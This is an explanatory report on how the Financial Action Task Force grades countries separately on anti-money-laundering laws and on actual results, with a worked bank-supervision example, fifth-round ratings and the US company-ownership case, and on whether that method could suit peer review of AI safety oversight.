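# Rating effectiveness separately from paper compliance in international AI safety peer review

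## Why a review might grade results apart from laws

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is the intergovernmental body that sets the international standards against money laundering. Countries review one another against those standards. Under a method FATF adopted in 2013, each review gives a country one set of grades for its laws and institutions and another for the results it gets. These grades can differ widely. For example, a country may earn a good grade for a sound law on company ownership even if it can't identify the owners.

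Malaysia shows a mild gap between legal compliance and results. FinTech Global's *Malaysia’s AML reforms under the FATF spotlight in 2025* reported that by 2025 FATF had rated the country at least "largely compliant" on all 40 of its Recommendations. The last gaps Malaysia closed concerned company ownership. In a new evaluation in December 2025, it received a "moderate", the second lowest of four grades, for preventing the misuse of companies (FATF, 2026). The comparison is loose because the legal grades ended a follow-up process that dated back to 2015, while the grade for results came from a fresh evaluation under a revised method.

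Rules on company ownership are meant to reveal the "beneficial owner", the human being who ultimately owns or controls a company. Transparency International EU's *Public Access to Beneficial Ownership Registers in the European Union* (2026) sets the threshold for beneficial ownership at 25% of the shares, voting rights or other ownership interests, and also counts people who control or benefit from a company through a chain of other companies and trusts. A law can require every company to report this person to a register. But if companies file false names and nobody checks them, the register will have an entry for every company and still be of little use for finding out who owns them.

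Across 120 evaluations, FATF (2022) found adequate laws and structures on company ownership in 52% of jurisdictions and substantial effectiveness in 9%. Part of the gap arises because the legal grades include improvements that countries made after their evaluations, while the effectiveness grades do not. But FATF's thirtieth-anniversary history, *Financial Action Task Force* (2019), had already attributed the problem to countries not using their laws effectively. At that time, no country had earned the top grade for effectiveness on company ownership. Austria and Latvia have since done so, while Belgium, Italy and Singapore joined Malaysia at "moderate". Italy did better on other outcomes, earning "substantial" on eight of the eleven that FATF grades, according to ACAMS's *Beneficial Ownership Gaps Mar Italy's Otherwise Solid FATF Scorecard*.

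### Money laundering and the body that reviews the controls

Money laundering means disguising the proceeds of crime as lawful income so that they can be spent or invested. A drug dealer might pass cash through a restaurant's till, move it between companies in several countries, and then buy a flat with it. Nobody has a reliable measure of how much money is laundered, which makes it hard to grade how well a country's controls reduce it. In 1998 Michel Camdessus, then head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), suggested a consensus range of 2 to 5% of world GDP, but that figure deserves little weight. In *Global Surveillance of Dirty Money*, an independent study of how the IMF and FATF assess countries, Halliday, Levi and Reuter (2014) found the methods for estimating criminal proceeds weak and the estimates in the country reports they read unpersuasive.

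An anti-money-laundering regime starts by requiring private firms, including banks, money transfer services, cryptocurrency exchanges, estate agents, lawyers and accountants, to identify their customers, keep records and report suspicious transactions. The reports go to a financial intelligence unit, a public office that analyses them and passes leads to investigators. Supervisors check that the firms meet their duties. Police, prosecutors and courts are supposed to turn the leads into convictions and confiscated assets, often with help from abroad, since the money seldom stays in one country.

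The leaders of the G7, a group of large industrial democracies, created FATF at their Paris summit in July 1989 to combat the laundering of drug money. Within a year, its 16 members had agreed on the 40 Recommendations, a list of legal, regulatory and operational measures that every country should have. FATF added terrorist financing to its mandate after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and the financing of weapons of mass destruction in 2012. It lists 38 member jurisdictions, including Russia, whose membership it suspended in February 2023. According to FATF's *Consolidated assessment ratings*, 205 jurisdictions have committed themselves to the Recommendations through nine regional bodies.

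FATF checks on countries by peer review, which it calls "mutual evaluation". Experts from other countries assess one country's regime against a shared standard. In the first exercise of 1991, countries reported on themselves. That September, France, Sweden and the United Kingdom volunteered to let examiners from other members assess them instead. FATF's *Mutual Evaluations* explains that the country under review has to show the other members that its system works. A country that cannot produce the evidence gets a poor grade, even if its system might be working.

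### Four steps from a law to a result

The first set of grades covers what FATF calls technical compliance, the extent to which the required laws, powers and institutions exist. The everyday term is "paper compliance", which is slightly unfair because an agency with a budget and legal powers exists on more than paper. The second set covers effectiveness, which FATF's methodology for its current round of reviews defines as "The extent to which the defined outcomes are achieved" (FATF, 2022).

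Two steps separate a law from its outcome, and reviewers easily mistake them for the outcome. The table shows all four stages, from law to outcome, for both company ownership and the oversight of advanced AI. The entries are illustrations and do not describe any particular country.

| Step | Company ownership | AI oversight |
|---|---|---|
| **Law**: rules and powers that exist | A statute obliges companies to report their beneficial owners to a register | A statute obliges developers to test new models for dangerous abilities before release |
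| **Activity**: the work that the law sets in motion | Companies file names, and registry staff compare them with identity records | Developers run the tests, and a regulator hires people who can judge them |
| **Output**: something an authority does or produces | The registry fines companies for false filings and answers requests from the police | The regulator inspects a developer, publishes a report or orders a delay |
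| **Outcome**: a change in the world that the regime exists to bring about | Investigators can name the real owners, and criminals find it harder to hide money behind companies | Developers release fewer dangerous models |

Each step can succeed while the next one fails. Suspicious transaction reports, for example, are easy to count, and a rising number looks like progress. But Halliday and colleagues point out that in most countries the authorities seriously investigate only a modest share of them. If supervisors press banks to report more and the number of investigators stays the same, investigators can end up acting on fewer reports than before. The counts are also hard to compare across countries. In some countries banks report at the slightest concern, while in others they report only after looking into the matter themselves. Halliday and colleagues found no empirical basis for preferring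 one practice to the other.

The chain in the table is close to one that Halliday and colleagues use, but theirs splits the last step in two. They ask whether a country has reached the ultimate goal by any route, and separately whether the regime made a difference. Money laundering might fall because a drug market collapsed, with the new law contributing nothing. The same problem would arise for AI in any year without a serious accident, which could be explained by careful oversight, luck, or the fact that nobody in the country builds advanced models.

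FATF uses the word "outcome" more loosely than the table does. It grades effectiveness on eleven results, which it calls Immediate Outcomes. These include authorities investigating and prosecuting laundering and confiscating the proceeds of crime, but under the definitions above, prosecutions and confiscations are outputs. The looser usage has a practical reason, which is that courts record confiscations, but undetected laundering leaves no records. Halliday and colleagues warned early on that finding evidence of real outcomes might prove so daunting that assessors would go back to treating processes as a substitute.

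The legal grades are still needed. In FATF's view, a country with poor laws is unlikely to have an effective system, and bad laws are in many cases the main reason for bad results. The methodology allows for exceptions, such as a low-risk country or one with its own safeguards that the Recommendations do not require. But FATF does not assume that a country with all the right laws is also effective, which seems to be the best argument for giving two grades instead of a single blended one. Low marks on both suggest that the country should start with its statutes. High marks for law and low marks for results point to a failure in staffing, enforcement or the design of the law itself, which an average of the two would hide.

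### Why FATF changed its method in 2013

FATF's early reviews concentrated on laws because many countries had not made money laundering a crime when the organisation began. Peer pressure seems to have worked quickly. By 1993 nearly all members had criminalised the laundering of drug money, and the rest were in the process of doing so. It is reasonable for a review to check whether laws exist when most members are starting without them.

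By the third round of reviews, from 2003 to 2012, most countries had had more than a decade to legislate, and many had copied the Recommendations into national law. FATF says the reviews still found a "tick-box approach". In its examples, some countries' authorities lacked the capacity to use financial intelligence in an investigation. Some supervisors understood the risks in their sectors but did not share that knowledge with the firms, and some supervisors did not check whether banks identified beneficial owners.

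FATF has an interest in presenting this as lessons learnt, and the outside account is harsher. Halliday and colleagues conducted more than 65 interviews in the IMF's legal department, studied four of the Fund's country assessments closely and visited three of the countries. They concluded that third-round assessors had looked only at whether laws existed and programmes were running, which are the first steps of the chain. Mauritius, for instance, received a "partially compliant" rating on supervision partly because its regulations were not explicit enough about money transfer and currency exchange businesses. The assessors did not ask whether anyone was laundering large sums through such businesses.

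The study also found that countries with high corruption and huge illicit flows had received grades on core Recommendations similar to those of much cleaner countries. No serious research had shown that countries with better compliance scores had smaller laundering problems. The study's sample was small and over-represented rich countries, and the authors say that it does not represent all assessments. But they and FATF agree that the third-round grades gave little indication of whether the controls worked.

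FATF (2013) announced the new method on February 22, 2013, keeping the legal assessment and adding a separate assessment of effectiveness with its own scale from "low" to "high". Bjørn Aamo, then FATF's president, said that it "lays the foundation for a systematic assessment of the effectiveness of national systems". FATF describes itself as the first international body to assess its members in this way. Halliday and colleagues, who had strongly criticised the third round, thought the importance of the distinction could "scarcely be overstated" because it let people ask in public whether a country with high marks for compliance was any better protected. They were writing in January 2014, before the new method had much of a record.

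### The same question for AI

Governments have signed declarations on AI safety. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have published policies on what they will test for and when they would hold a model back. A reader can compare how much these documents promise, but cannot tell from them which promises change anyone's conduct. A company may have promised only what it was going to do anyway, and a state may have passed a law that its regulator lacks the staff to enforce. An oversight regime, meaning the laws, authorities and practices by which a state supervises AI developers, could therefore have strong laws and still fail to produce results, with no sign of the failure in the text.

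The complaint that led FATF to change its method applies to AI as well, but it is less clear that the remedy does. FATF spent more than twenty years getting laws passed before it graded results, and it had one agreed list of Recommendations to work from. Reviewers of AI oversight would have to grade results while countries were still deciding what the rules should be. They would also have to work faster. FATF's current round, which began in 2024, runs on a six-year cycle, down from an average of ten, according to FATF's *The 2022 and 2013 Methodologies for Assessing Technical Compliance*, but even six years is a long time in AI.

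A good answer to whether AI commitments could be reviewed in this way requires a method specific enough that assessors from different countries would give similar grades on the same facts. It also requires evidence on how FATF's method has performed since 2013, especially on whether countries with better grades are harder places to launder money or have only become better at preparing for a review. Finally, it requires indicators suited to AI, meaning observable facts that would count as evidence of whether an outcome is being achieved. FATF's assessors can at least count convictions and confiscated assets, but AI oversight has no obvious equivalent.

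## How the Financial Action Task Force grades effectiveness

A full FATF review gives a country 40 grades for its laws and institutions (one for each Recommendation) and 11 for its results. Assessors decide the first 40 by working through lists of requirements. They decide the other 11 by answering open questions and then forming an overall judgement, which makes those grades harder to produce consistently and for outsiders to check. The current rules for both date from February 2022. FATF has amended them several times since, most recently in June 2026, but the wording and numbering below come from the February 2024 version.

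### One objective and eleven outcomes

FATF arranges its aims in a hierarchy. Its single high-level objective is to protect the financial system and the wider economy from money laundering and from the financing of terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. Three broad goals, called Intermediate Outcomes, come below that objective, and the eleven Immediate Outcomes are at the bottom.

| Intermediate Outcome | Immediate Outcomes that feed into it |
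|---|---|
| Policy and cooperation reduce the risks | 1. The country understands its risks and coordinates its policies against them. 2. It exchanges information and evidence with other countries and acts with them against criminals and their assets. |
| Criminal and terrorist money stays out of the financial system and other sectors, or firms detect and report it | 3. Supervisors oversee banks, other financial institutions and cryptocurrency firms, which apply controls and report suspicions. 4. The same holds for lawyers, estate agents and other non-financial businesses. 5. Criminals cannot misuse companies and trusts, and authorities can find out who owns them. 6. Authorities use financial intelligence in their investigations. |
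| Authorities detect and disrupt laundering and terrorist financing, punish offenders and take their money | 7. Authorities investigate, prosecute and punish laundering. 8. They confiscate the proceeds of crime. 9. They investigate, prosecute and punish terrorist financing. 10. Terrorists cannot raise, move or use funds. 11. Nor can people involved in spreading weapons of mass destruction. |

Assessors grade only the eleven Immediate Outcomes. They may refer to the upper levels when they summarise a country's overall performance, but they do not grade them, so no FATF review contains a grade for whether a country has less money laundering than before. They do not grade particular agencies either. This limits assessors to questions they can answer, but they never test the method's underlying assumption that good grades on the eleven outcomes mean a safer financial system.

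The outcomes also overlap. A country that misunderstands its risks (Immediate Outcome 1) will probably send its inspectors to the wrong banks (Immediate Outcome 3). FATF tells assessors to analyse such a problem once and give it the most weight under the outcome where it matters most, and less elsewhere. This limits double counting, but the eleven grades are still not independent.

### Two scales that do not line up

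Both scales have four steps, and it is tempting to read across from one to the other.

| Legal grade | Basis | Effectiveness grade | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant | No shortcomings | High | Country achieves the outcome to a very large extent; minor improvements needed |
| Largely compliant | Minor shortcomings | Substantial | To a large extent; moderate improvements needed |
| Partially compliant | Moderate shortcomings | Moderate | To some extent; major improvements needed |
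| Non-compliant | Major shortcomings | Low | Not at all or to a negligible extent; fundamental improvements needed |

The two scales use the same adjectives one grade apart. A country with moderate shortcomings in its law gets the third-highest grade, while a country that needs moderate improvements in its results gets the second-highest. A country can also have some shortcomings and still get the top grade for results, but not for law. The effectiveness scale is therefore worded more leniently, although assessors may apply it more strictly than the wording suggests. A rating of "moderate" effectiveness means that the country needs major improvements, though it is easy to mistake for a decent pass.

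Assessors can mark a Recommendation "not applicable" because of a country's structure, law or institutions, but they have to grade all eleven Immediate Outcomes.

### How assessors reach a grade

Recommendation 1 shows how the legal side works. Its criteria require a country, among other things, to assess its money-laundering and terrorist-financing risks, keep the assessment up to date and name an authority to coordinate the work. Assessors mark each criterion as met, mostly met, partly met or not met. They then weigh the criteria by their importance in that country instead of counting them, so one serious gap can justify a "non-compliant" rating even if the country meets every other criterion. Assessors consider only rules in force by the end of their visit, which excludes bills still before parliament.

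For each Immediate Outcome, FATF first describes an effective system, which serves as the benchmark. It then sets out mandatory questions, called core issues, most of which start with "how well" or "to what extent". Next, it lists examples of information, such as data and documents, that could help to answer the questions, and specific factors that normally produce the outcome, such as trained staff or cooperation between agencies. Assessors use the information to judge whether the country gets results, and the factors to work out why it does or doesn't and therefore what to recommend.

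Neither list is compulsory or complete. Assessors do not have to go through every factor if they find a country plainly effective, or plainly ineffective for a basic reason such as a missing law. The factors are most useful where an outcome depends on a series of steps. Immediate Outcome 7, for example, depends on police investigating, prosecutors bringing charges and courts passing sentence. Excellent investigations achieve little if prosecutors drop the cases, so assessors need to find which step is failing.

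Assessors turn the answers into a grade by judgment, not by formula. FATF warns them against treating the core issues as a checklist or counting deficiencies, since a country's strengths may offset several small weaknesses. Assessors must explain in the report how much weight they gave each core issue and why. Other members can then challenge that reasoning, but two competent teams could still weigh the same facts differently.

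Assessors weight their findings largely by risk and by "materiality", FATF's term for how much a sector or issue matters in a particular economy. They classify each part of the financial and non-financial sectors as highly, moderately or less important, based on its size, cross-border business, use of cash and risks. In a country whose banks hold nearly all the money, weak supervision of banks lowers the grade far more than weak supervision of a few currency exchanges. Assessors start from the country's own risk assessment but check it against other credible sources. If they find it unreasonable and cannot agree with the authorities, they explain the disagreement in the report and use their own view.

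Corruption, political instability or weak courts may well explain a country's poor results, and assessors should point this out, but they still hold every country to the same standard. This is hard on officials who cannot fix their country's courts, but grades that made allowances for weak courts would be less useful to a foreign bank deciding how far to rely on the country's controls.

### The burden of proof and the use of numbers

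If the assessed country does not supply evidence that its system works, FATF writes, "assessors can only conclude that the system is not effective". Without this rule, a few visiting assessors would have to prove failure from records that the government holds, which they could hardly do. The rule also removes the government's incentive to withhold evidence of failure.

Because countries must show assessors that their systems work, a low grade can reflect either poor supervision or poor record-keeping. Countries with good statistics and civil servants who write well have an advantage that has little to do with how well they catch criminals. The same rule would probably matter even more for AI, because much of the evidence on dangerous capabilities is commercially sensitive or classified. A government that refused to show how it tests models would get the same grade as one that does not test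 them.

Some evidence comes from other countries. Under the procedures that accompany the methodology (FATF, 2022), other members can report how well the assessed country has cooperated with them, for example when they asked for bank records or help with an extradition. Assessors can also ask particular countries that are likely to know. The assessed country sees this feedback and can respond to it. The feedback is a useful check on what the country reports about itself because other governments have dealt with it first-hand, though they may soften their criticism for diplomatic reasons.

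FATF stresses that grading effectiveness is "not a statistical exercise". Assessors should use numbers, but interpret them in light of the country's circumstances. They should be particularly careful when comparing countries' figures, because risks, legal systems and methods of data collection differ so much. A high level of output also does not always help to achieve the outcome. For example, investigators may receive more suspicious transaction reports than they have time to examine. Interpreting figures in context makes it harder for a country to earn a good grade by inflating its counts, but it also means that no set number of inspections or convictions guarantees a "substantial" rating.

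### A worked example: supervising banks

Immediate Outcome 3 covers the supervision of banks, other financial institutions and cryptocurrency firms. Of the eleven outcomes, it is probably the closest to the work of an AI regulator. In FATF's description of an effective system, supervisors keep criminals from owning or running these firms, find breaches and respond to them in proportion to the risk. The firms understand their exposure, check who their customers are and report suspicions. Over time, compliance improves and less laundering happens within the firms. The outcome relates mainly to 17 Recommendations and parts of three others, so a country receives many grades for its laws in this area but only one for results.

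In an invented country with 150 banks, the supervisor has the legal power to enter any bank, demand any document, impose fines and withdraw licences. Assessors have rated the country "compliant" or "largely compliant" on every relevant Recommendation. But the supervisor has only a few inspectors, who visit six banks a year in rotation and so reach each bank once every 25 years, and it has never fined anyone. The table lists FATF's six core issues in shortened form, some of the data FATF suggests, and what assessors might find in this country.

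| Core issue | Data that could help | Finding in the invented country |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 How well do licensing and other controls keep criminals from owning or managing firms, and how well do authorities detect and deal with breaches? | Licence applications approved, rejected and withdrawn, with reasons | Good. The supervisor vets every applicant and has rejected several |
| 3.2 How well do supervisors understand the risks, and help firms to understand the risks and their duties? | Supervisors' risk models, manuals and guidance; training and meetings with firms | Mixed. The guidance is sound, but what the supervisor knows about individual banks is years out of date |
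| 3.3 How well do firms understand their own risks? | Firms' internal risk assessments | Mixed. The large international banks do, while many small ones have copied a template |
| 3.4 How well do firms apply their obligations, including customer checks, extra checks on high-risk customers, reporting and internal controls? | Accounts refused because of incomplete checks; time taken to give authorities customer data; number and quality of suspicious transaction reports | Mixed, with the same split between large and small banks |
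| 3.5 How well do supervisors monitor compliance, with a view to reducing the risks? | Frequency and scope of inspections, and how supervisors adjust them to risk | Poor. Visits are rare and the rotation ignores risk |
| 3.6 To what extent has supervision had a demonstrable positive effect on compliance over time? | Breaches found, remedies and fines, and how firms changed afterwards | The supervisor has no evidence of any effect |

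Assessors give equal weight to the supervisors' work and the firms' own conduct. On these facts, the most likely grade is "moderate". The country achieves the outcome to some extent through its licensing controls and the better banks, but it still needs a major improvement, which is to rebuild its inspection programme. FATF supplies no model answers, so this grade is an interpretation of its rules. If the small banks handled most of the high-risk business, "low" would be defensible. "Substantial" would be possible if the inspectors spent their six visits on the riskiest banks, monitored the others through regular data returns and could show that compliance had improved.

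A large increase in inspections would not be enough by itself. Suppose the supervisor hired dozens of inspectors, who visited every bank each year and checked only that it had a written policy. Inspections would rise 25-fold, but the supervisor would still have no evidence for core issue 3.6, which requires it to show that its work changed how banks behave. That issue seems the most demanding of the six and the most worth copying for AI. An AI regulator could meet every developer and read every safety report without causing any developer to change a release.

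Harsh controls can still fall short of a good grade. The specific factors for this outcome include whether the controls shut legitimate customers out of the financial system and what supervisors do to stop firms from dropping entire categories of customers to avoid risk.

FATF assessors interview supervisors, the financial intelligence unit and firms, and they may use questionnaires and case studies. FATF does not expect them to examine any bank's operations in depth, and they do not try to open an account under a false name. The grade therefore depends heavily on what people inside the system report and can document.

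### How the legal grade affects the grade for results

The two sets of grades are not independent. The same team awards both, and it has preliminary legal grades about three months before it visits the country. FATF instructs assessors to take legal compliance into account when they judge results. If they conclude that a country gets reasonable results despite weak law, they must fully justify this with specific reasons. If they find poor results despite strong law, they need only give the explanation that accompanies every grade.

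Assessors are instructed to consider a country's legal record when they grade its results, so the method itself produces some of the correlation between good laws and good results. That makes the correlation weak evidence that laws cause results. A much higher grade for law than for results is more informative, because the assessors gave the low grade for results even though they knew the legal record was strong.

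Assessors can also credit conduct that no law requires. FATF requires enforceable rules for legal compliance, so an industry code or a supervisor's non-binding guidance does not count towards it, but either may count towards effectiveness if it helps. This would suit AI, where many commitments are voluntary. A developer's testing policy would not improve its government's grade for legal compliance, but could improve its grade for effectiveness if the developer followed the policy and releases became safer.

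Assessors consider penalties in both grades. For the legal grade, they check whether the law provides a wide enough range of penalties to match small and large breaches. For the effectiveness grade, they check whether the penalties that authorities have actually imposed were proportionate, brought the offender into line and deterred others. On penalties, the invented supervisor above would do well in the legal grade but badly in the effectiveness grade.

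### From the first papers to publication

FATF says a complete review takes up to 18 months. Its president appoints the assessors, and the country under review has no say in the choice. A team usually has five or six experts, including at least one each in law, finance and law enforcement. FATF requires them to pass a training course first. Three reviewers from other countries or international bodies comment on the team's work but cannot change it.

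Under FATF's procedures as of April 2022, which it has since amended, formal preparation starts at least seven months before the visit. The country submits its legal changes and an account of its risks. The assessors then write a scoping note that lists the areas that deserve more or less attention. They try to agree on it with the country, but they make the final decision. About four months before the visit, the country sends its evidence on every core issue under all eleven outcomes. The assessors return their initial findings and requests for more information two months later.

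The on-site visit takes around 13 to 16 working days, including nine or ten days of meetings. Assessors can speak to banks and other private firms without officials in the room if they think officials would inhibit the conversation. Before leaving, the assessors agree on preliminary ratings among themselves and give the country a written summary of their main findings.

At least 27 weeks pass between the end of the visit and the debate in the Plenary, FATF's decision-making body, which meets three times a year. The country comments on two drafts, the reviewers comment on the second, and the assessors meet the country in person to settle disagreements. A working group then narrows the open questions to usually five, and at most seven, which the Plenary discusses for three or four hours.

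Members can overrule the assessors only by consensus, and the assessed country has no vote. A single government that agrees with the assessors can therefore keep a proposed grade in place, even if a group of states friendly to the assessed country wants to raise it, or if the grade is a mistake. The rule applies only at the end of the process. For months before that, the country can try to persuade the assessors, who can change a draft grade without anyone's consent.

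After the Plenary adopts a report, the countries in FATF's global network check it for quality and consistency. FATF usually publishes it about two months after the Plenary. The grades describe the country as it was when the assessors visited. Canada's report, for example, describes the country's system in November 2025 (FATF, 2026), and the Plenary adopted it in June 2026 (FATF, 2026, meeting summary). A seven-month delay probably matters little for bank supervision, where institutions change slowly, but an AI developer could release several new models in that time.

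### What the country has to do next

Assessors put their most important advice in Key Recommended Actions, which address outcomes graded "moderate" or "low" and serious weaknesses in the related law. Each Immediate Outcome should normally have no more than two or three. FATF wants the actions to be measurable and have deadlines, but it discourages assessors from dictating details such as whom to prosecute. Its president sends the list to the responsible minister, so the report is less likely to stay with the officials who handled the review.

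Members have about three years to fully or largely address all of these actions. Six Recommendations carry extra weight in deciding how closely FATF monitors a member. They cover the crimes of money laundering and terrorist financing, sanctions against terrorists, customer checks, record-keeping and suspicious transaction reports. Under the April 2022 procedures, FATF monitors a member more closely if its grades meet any one of the following thresholds.

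| Type of follow-up | Legal grades that trigger it | Effectiveness grades that trigger it | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | None; this is the default | None | The country reports on its own progress after three years |
| Enhanced | Five or more "partially compliant", or any "non-compliant", or "partially compliant" on any of the six | "Moderate" on six or more outcomes, or "low" on any | Experts from other countries analyse the progress after three years |
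| International Co-operation Review Group | 15 or more "partially compliant" or "non-compliant", or three or more of these among the six | "Low" or "moderate" on nine or more outcomes with at least two "low", or "low" on six or more | FATF monitors the country more directly, which can lead to the grey list, its public list of countries with strategic deficiencies |

Crossing a threshold has automatic consequences, although the grades rest on judgement. A sixth "moderate" is enough to move a country from reporting on its own progress to having other countries check it. Governments therefore have a strong reason to dispute a single grade, even when the difference between "moderate" and "substantial" depends on how the assessors weighted one core issue.

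Countries that have changed their rules can ask for better legal grades during follow-up, but their eleven effectiveness grades stay the same until the next full evaluation. On effectiveness, FATF tracks only whether countries have carried out the Key Recommended Actions until then, on a scale from "fully addressed" to "not addressed". In regular follow-up, nobody analyses a country's claims about progress on results unless it reports that some actions remain unfinished. If a country's performance falls sharply between evaluations, the Plenary can ask for a report on the outcome concerned.

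### What changed in the fifth round

FATF's own members go first in the fifth round, and the regional bodies will adopt the new methodology as they finish their previous rounds. FATF presents the revision as a product of experience from the fourth round in several documents, including *FATF's Handout 5th Round Procedures*, but the basic design of two sets of grades and eleven outcomes remains. In its *Consolidated Processes and Procedures for Mutual Evaluations and Follow-Up*, FATF asks the regional bodies, the IMF and the World Bank to use the same or similar procedures, with some flexibility.

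The most visible change is the shorter, six-year cycle. FATF normally discusses two or three reports at each Plenary and holds three Plenaries a year, so it can discuss 36 to 54 reports in a cycle. The lower figure is just short of one report for each of its 38 listed members. Countries with older evaluations, higher risks and larger financial sectors are evaluated first.

Follow-up has become stricter. FATF (2022) warns that countries failing to fix their deficiencies within three years will automatically face measures, possibly including public statements of concern. It has also revised its listing process to focus on the countries that pose the greatest risk to the international financial system.

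Assessors now spend less time on law that has not changed. They re-examine a Recommendation if the country has altered the relevant rules or institutions, if FATF has revised the standard, or if something raises doubts about the old grade. Otherwise they carry over the earlier analysis. In grading effectiveness, FATF has put more emphasis on each country's major risks, to stop countries from concentrating on lower-risk areas where investigations are easier to launch and convictions easier to win.

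FATF also changed what two of the outcomes cover. In the fourth round, Immediate Outcome 3 covered the supervision of both financial and non-financial firms, and Immediate Outcome 4 covered how well all those firms applied their controls. In the fifth round, Immediate Outcome 3 covers both supervision and firms' controls in the financial sector, and Immediate Outcome 4 covers both in the non-financial sector. A country that moves from "moderate" to "substantial" on Immediate Outcome 3 between rounds may therefore not have improved its supervision, because the new grade includes how well its banks apply their controls and leaves out the supervision of its lawyers and estate agents.

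## What the published ratings show

FATF publishes all its grades, so outsiders can count and compare them. Most countries do better on law than on results, and a country's rank on one only weakly predicts its rank on the other. Outsiders have a much harder time telling from the grades whether they are accurate.

### The 2022 stocktake of 120 countries

By the end of 2021, 120 of the 205 jurisdictions committed to the Recommendations had a published evaluation under the 2013 method. FATF added up their grades in April 2022 and counted 76% of countries as having satisfactorily implemented the 40 Recommendations, up from 36% in 2012. It credits its own reviews for the rise. That is plausible, but nearly every country takes part, so there is no unreviewed group for comparison.

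The grades for results were much worse. For preventing laundering and terrorist financing in private firms, 97% of the countries had a "low" or "moderate" grade, so only three or four of the 120 did better. Only 10% had effective supervision. On company ownership, 52% of the countries had adequate law but only 9% were substantially effective, so at least 43% had adequate law without being substantially effective. FATF added that laundering prosecutions were rare in most countries, especially in complex or cross-border cases, and that authorities recovered only a tiny fraction of criminal proceeds.

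These averages combine two different groups. More than 80% of FATF's own members had good grades for understanding and responding to their risks, compared with only 19% of countries that belong solely to a regional body. FATF's explanation is that many governments had only recently assessed their risks and had not yet had time to act on the results.

Some of the gap between law and results comes from legal grades that countries raised in follow-up. Australia, for example, had 24 satisfactory legal grades in 2015 and 30 in 2024, while its eleven effectiveness grades did not change. This difference in timing is unlikely to explain most of the gap, at least on company ownership, where closing it would require about two fifths of all the countries to have become effective after their evaluations.

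### The first countries in the fifth round

The new fifth-round evaluations largely avoid the timing problem because both sets of grades describe a country at the time of the same visit. FATF's ratings table of May 26, 2026 covers seven countries and predates the evaluations of Canada and the United States. The table below adds the American grades, which FATF published on December 1. "Good" here means one of the top two grades on either scale. Recommendation 24 deals with the ownership of companies and Recommendation 25 with trusts and similar arrangements.

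| Country | Good legal grades (of 40) | Good grades for results (of 11) | Ownership law: companies / trusts | Ownership results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latvia | 39 | 10 | Largely / partially compliant | High |
| United States | 30 | 9 | Partially / partially compliant | Low |
| Italy | 36 | 8 | Partially / largely compliant | Moderate |
| Serbia | 36 | 7 | Largely / partially compliant | Substantial |
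| Singapore | 38 | 7 | Partially / partially compliant | Moderate |
| Malaysia | 40 | 6 | Largely compliant / compliant | Moderate |
| Austria | 39 | 3 | Largely / largely compliant | High |
| Belgium | 33 | 2 | Partially / largely compliant | Moderate |

Excluding the United States, the countries earned good grades on 93% of the Recommendations and 56% of the outcomes. The most useful comparison is between Austria and Latvia, which each have only one legal grade below "largely compliant". A review of law alone would rate them about the same, but Latvia has good grades on ten outcomes and Austria on only three. FATF evaluated Austria, while the Council of Europe's committee, MONEYVAL, evaluated Latvia, so some of the difference could come from the assessors. Still, Austria's eight "moderate" outcome grades would be enough on their own to put it in enhanced follow-up under the thresholds FATF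 set in 2022.

The United States has the opposite profile, with the fewest good legal grades of the eight and the second-most good grades for results.

The new grades also help explain the 97% figure from 2022, which dates from before FATF graded the financial and non-financial sectors separately. Of the seven countries in FATF's May table, all but Belgium reached "substantial" for the financial sector, but only Singapore did so for the non-financial sector. The old combined grade probably made many countries' banks look worse than they were and made their estate agents look better. The table covers only seven countries, none of them poor, so it can't show how common this is.

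### Company ownership in the United States

The American grades on company ownership changed as follows.

| Published | Law (Recommendation 24) | Results (Immediate Outcome 5) |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | Non-compliant | Low |
| March 2024 | Largely compliant | Not graded |
| December 2026 | Partially compliant | Low |

FATF's *United States' measures to combat money laundering and terrorist financing* (2016) summarises an evaluation that found a strong system with some major weaknesses. American authorities won more than 1,200 money laundering convictions a year and confiscated over $4.4 billion in 2014. The country got good grades on eight of the eleven outcomes. But gaps in the law kept investigators from getting accurate information on company owners in time, and FATF gave the United States the bottom grade in this area for both effectiveness and compliance.

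Congress then passed the Corporate Transparency Act, which required companies to report their beneficial owners to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the American financial intelligence unit. Companies had to give each owner's name, date of birth, address and an image of an identity document, and to report changes within 30 days. Anyone who wilfully filed false information risked a penalty of up to $500 a day and up to two years in prison. The act exempted 23 types of entity, mostly ones that other regulators already supervised. FinCEN's register opened on January 1, 2024.

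Less than three months later, FATF's *Anti-money laundering and counter-terrorist financing measures* (2024) raised the legal grade by two steps. An analyst from Canada's federal police did the assessment with support from one member of FATF's staff. They stated that they were not considering effectiveness. They expected the register to be accurate because companies had to certify their reports and faced penalties for lying. These rules, they wrote, "should ensure the information is accurate and updated on a timely basis". This forecast of how companies will behave is a reasonable basis for grading a law, but they had not examined whether companies were filing truthfully. The rule on who could search the register had also come into force too late for them to take it into account.

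With this upgrade the United States had 32 good legal grades out of 40, according to FATF's *United States' progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering* (2024). The reporting duty stayed in its original form for about another year. In March 2025 FinCEN exempted domestic companies, which had by then filed roughly 15 million reports. It announced a final rule with the same exemption on August 11, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). *FinCEN rule "essentially dead" for U.S. firms, compliance experts warn* (Randall, 2026) reported that the change left 99.9% of companies exempt. FinCEN also plans to delete the information it holds on Americans, citing privacy and data security. The act is still law. Nearly two dozen states have sued. They argue that the administration illegally repealed a law that Congress enacted, according to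 Law360's *AGs Sue To Block Treasury Rule Ending Shell Co. Reporting*.

FATF had planned no further check before the fifth-round evaluation. The United States therefore kept its "largely compliant" grade for about 21 months after most companies no longer had to report, even though legal grades are supposed to be the easy part of a review.

FATF sent its assessors in March 2026 (FATF, 2026). *FATF US evaluation 2026* (Pycraft, 2026), an opinion piece that quotes the resulting report at length, gives the main findings on ownership. The assessors estimated that 11,667 foreign companies a year would have to report, compared with the 32 million companies the original rule was meant to cover. They found no checks on the information companies submitted. American investigators could still identify owners in complex cases, but the information was scattered and slow to obtain, so they could not search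 systematically for companies involved in fraud, drug trafficking or sanctions evasion. FATF told the United States to "remove the exemption for reporting on US persons" and placed it in enhanced follow-up, though not on the grey list.

The rollback may not account for the whole fall from "largely" to "partially compliant". FATF toughened Recommendation 24 in 2022, and it tests countries against the updated standards in the fifth round. But the assessors did criticise the rollback, saying that the United States had narrowed the reporting duty without a clear justification based on risk.

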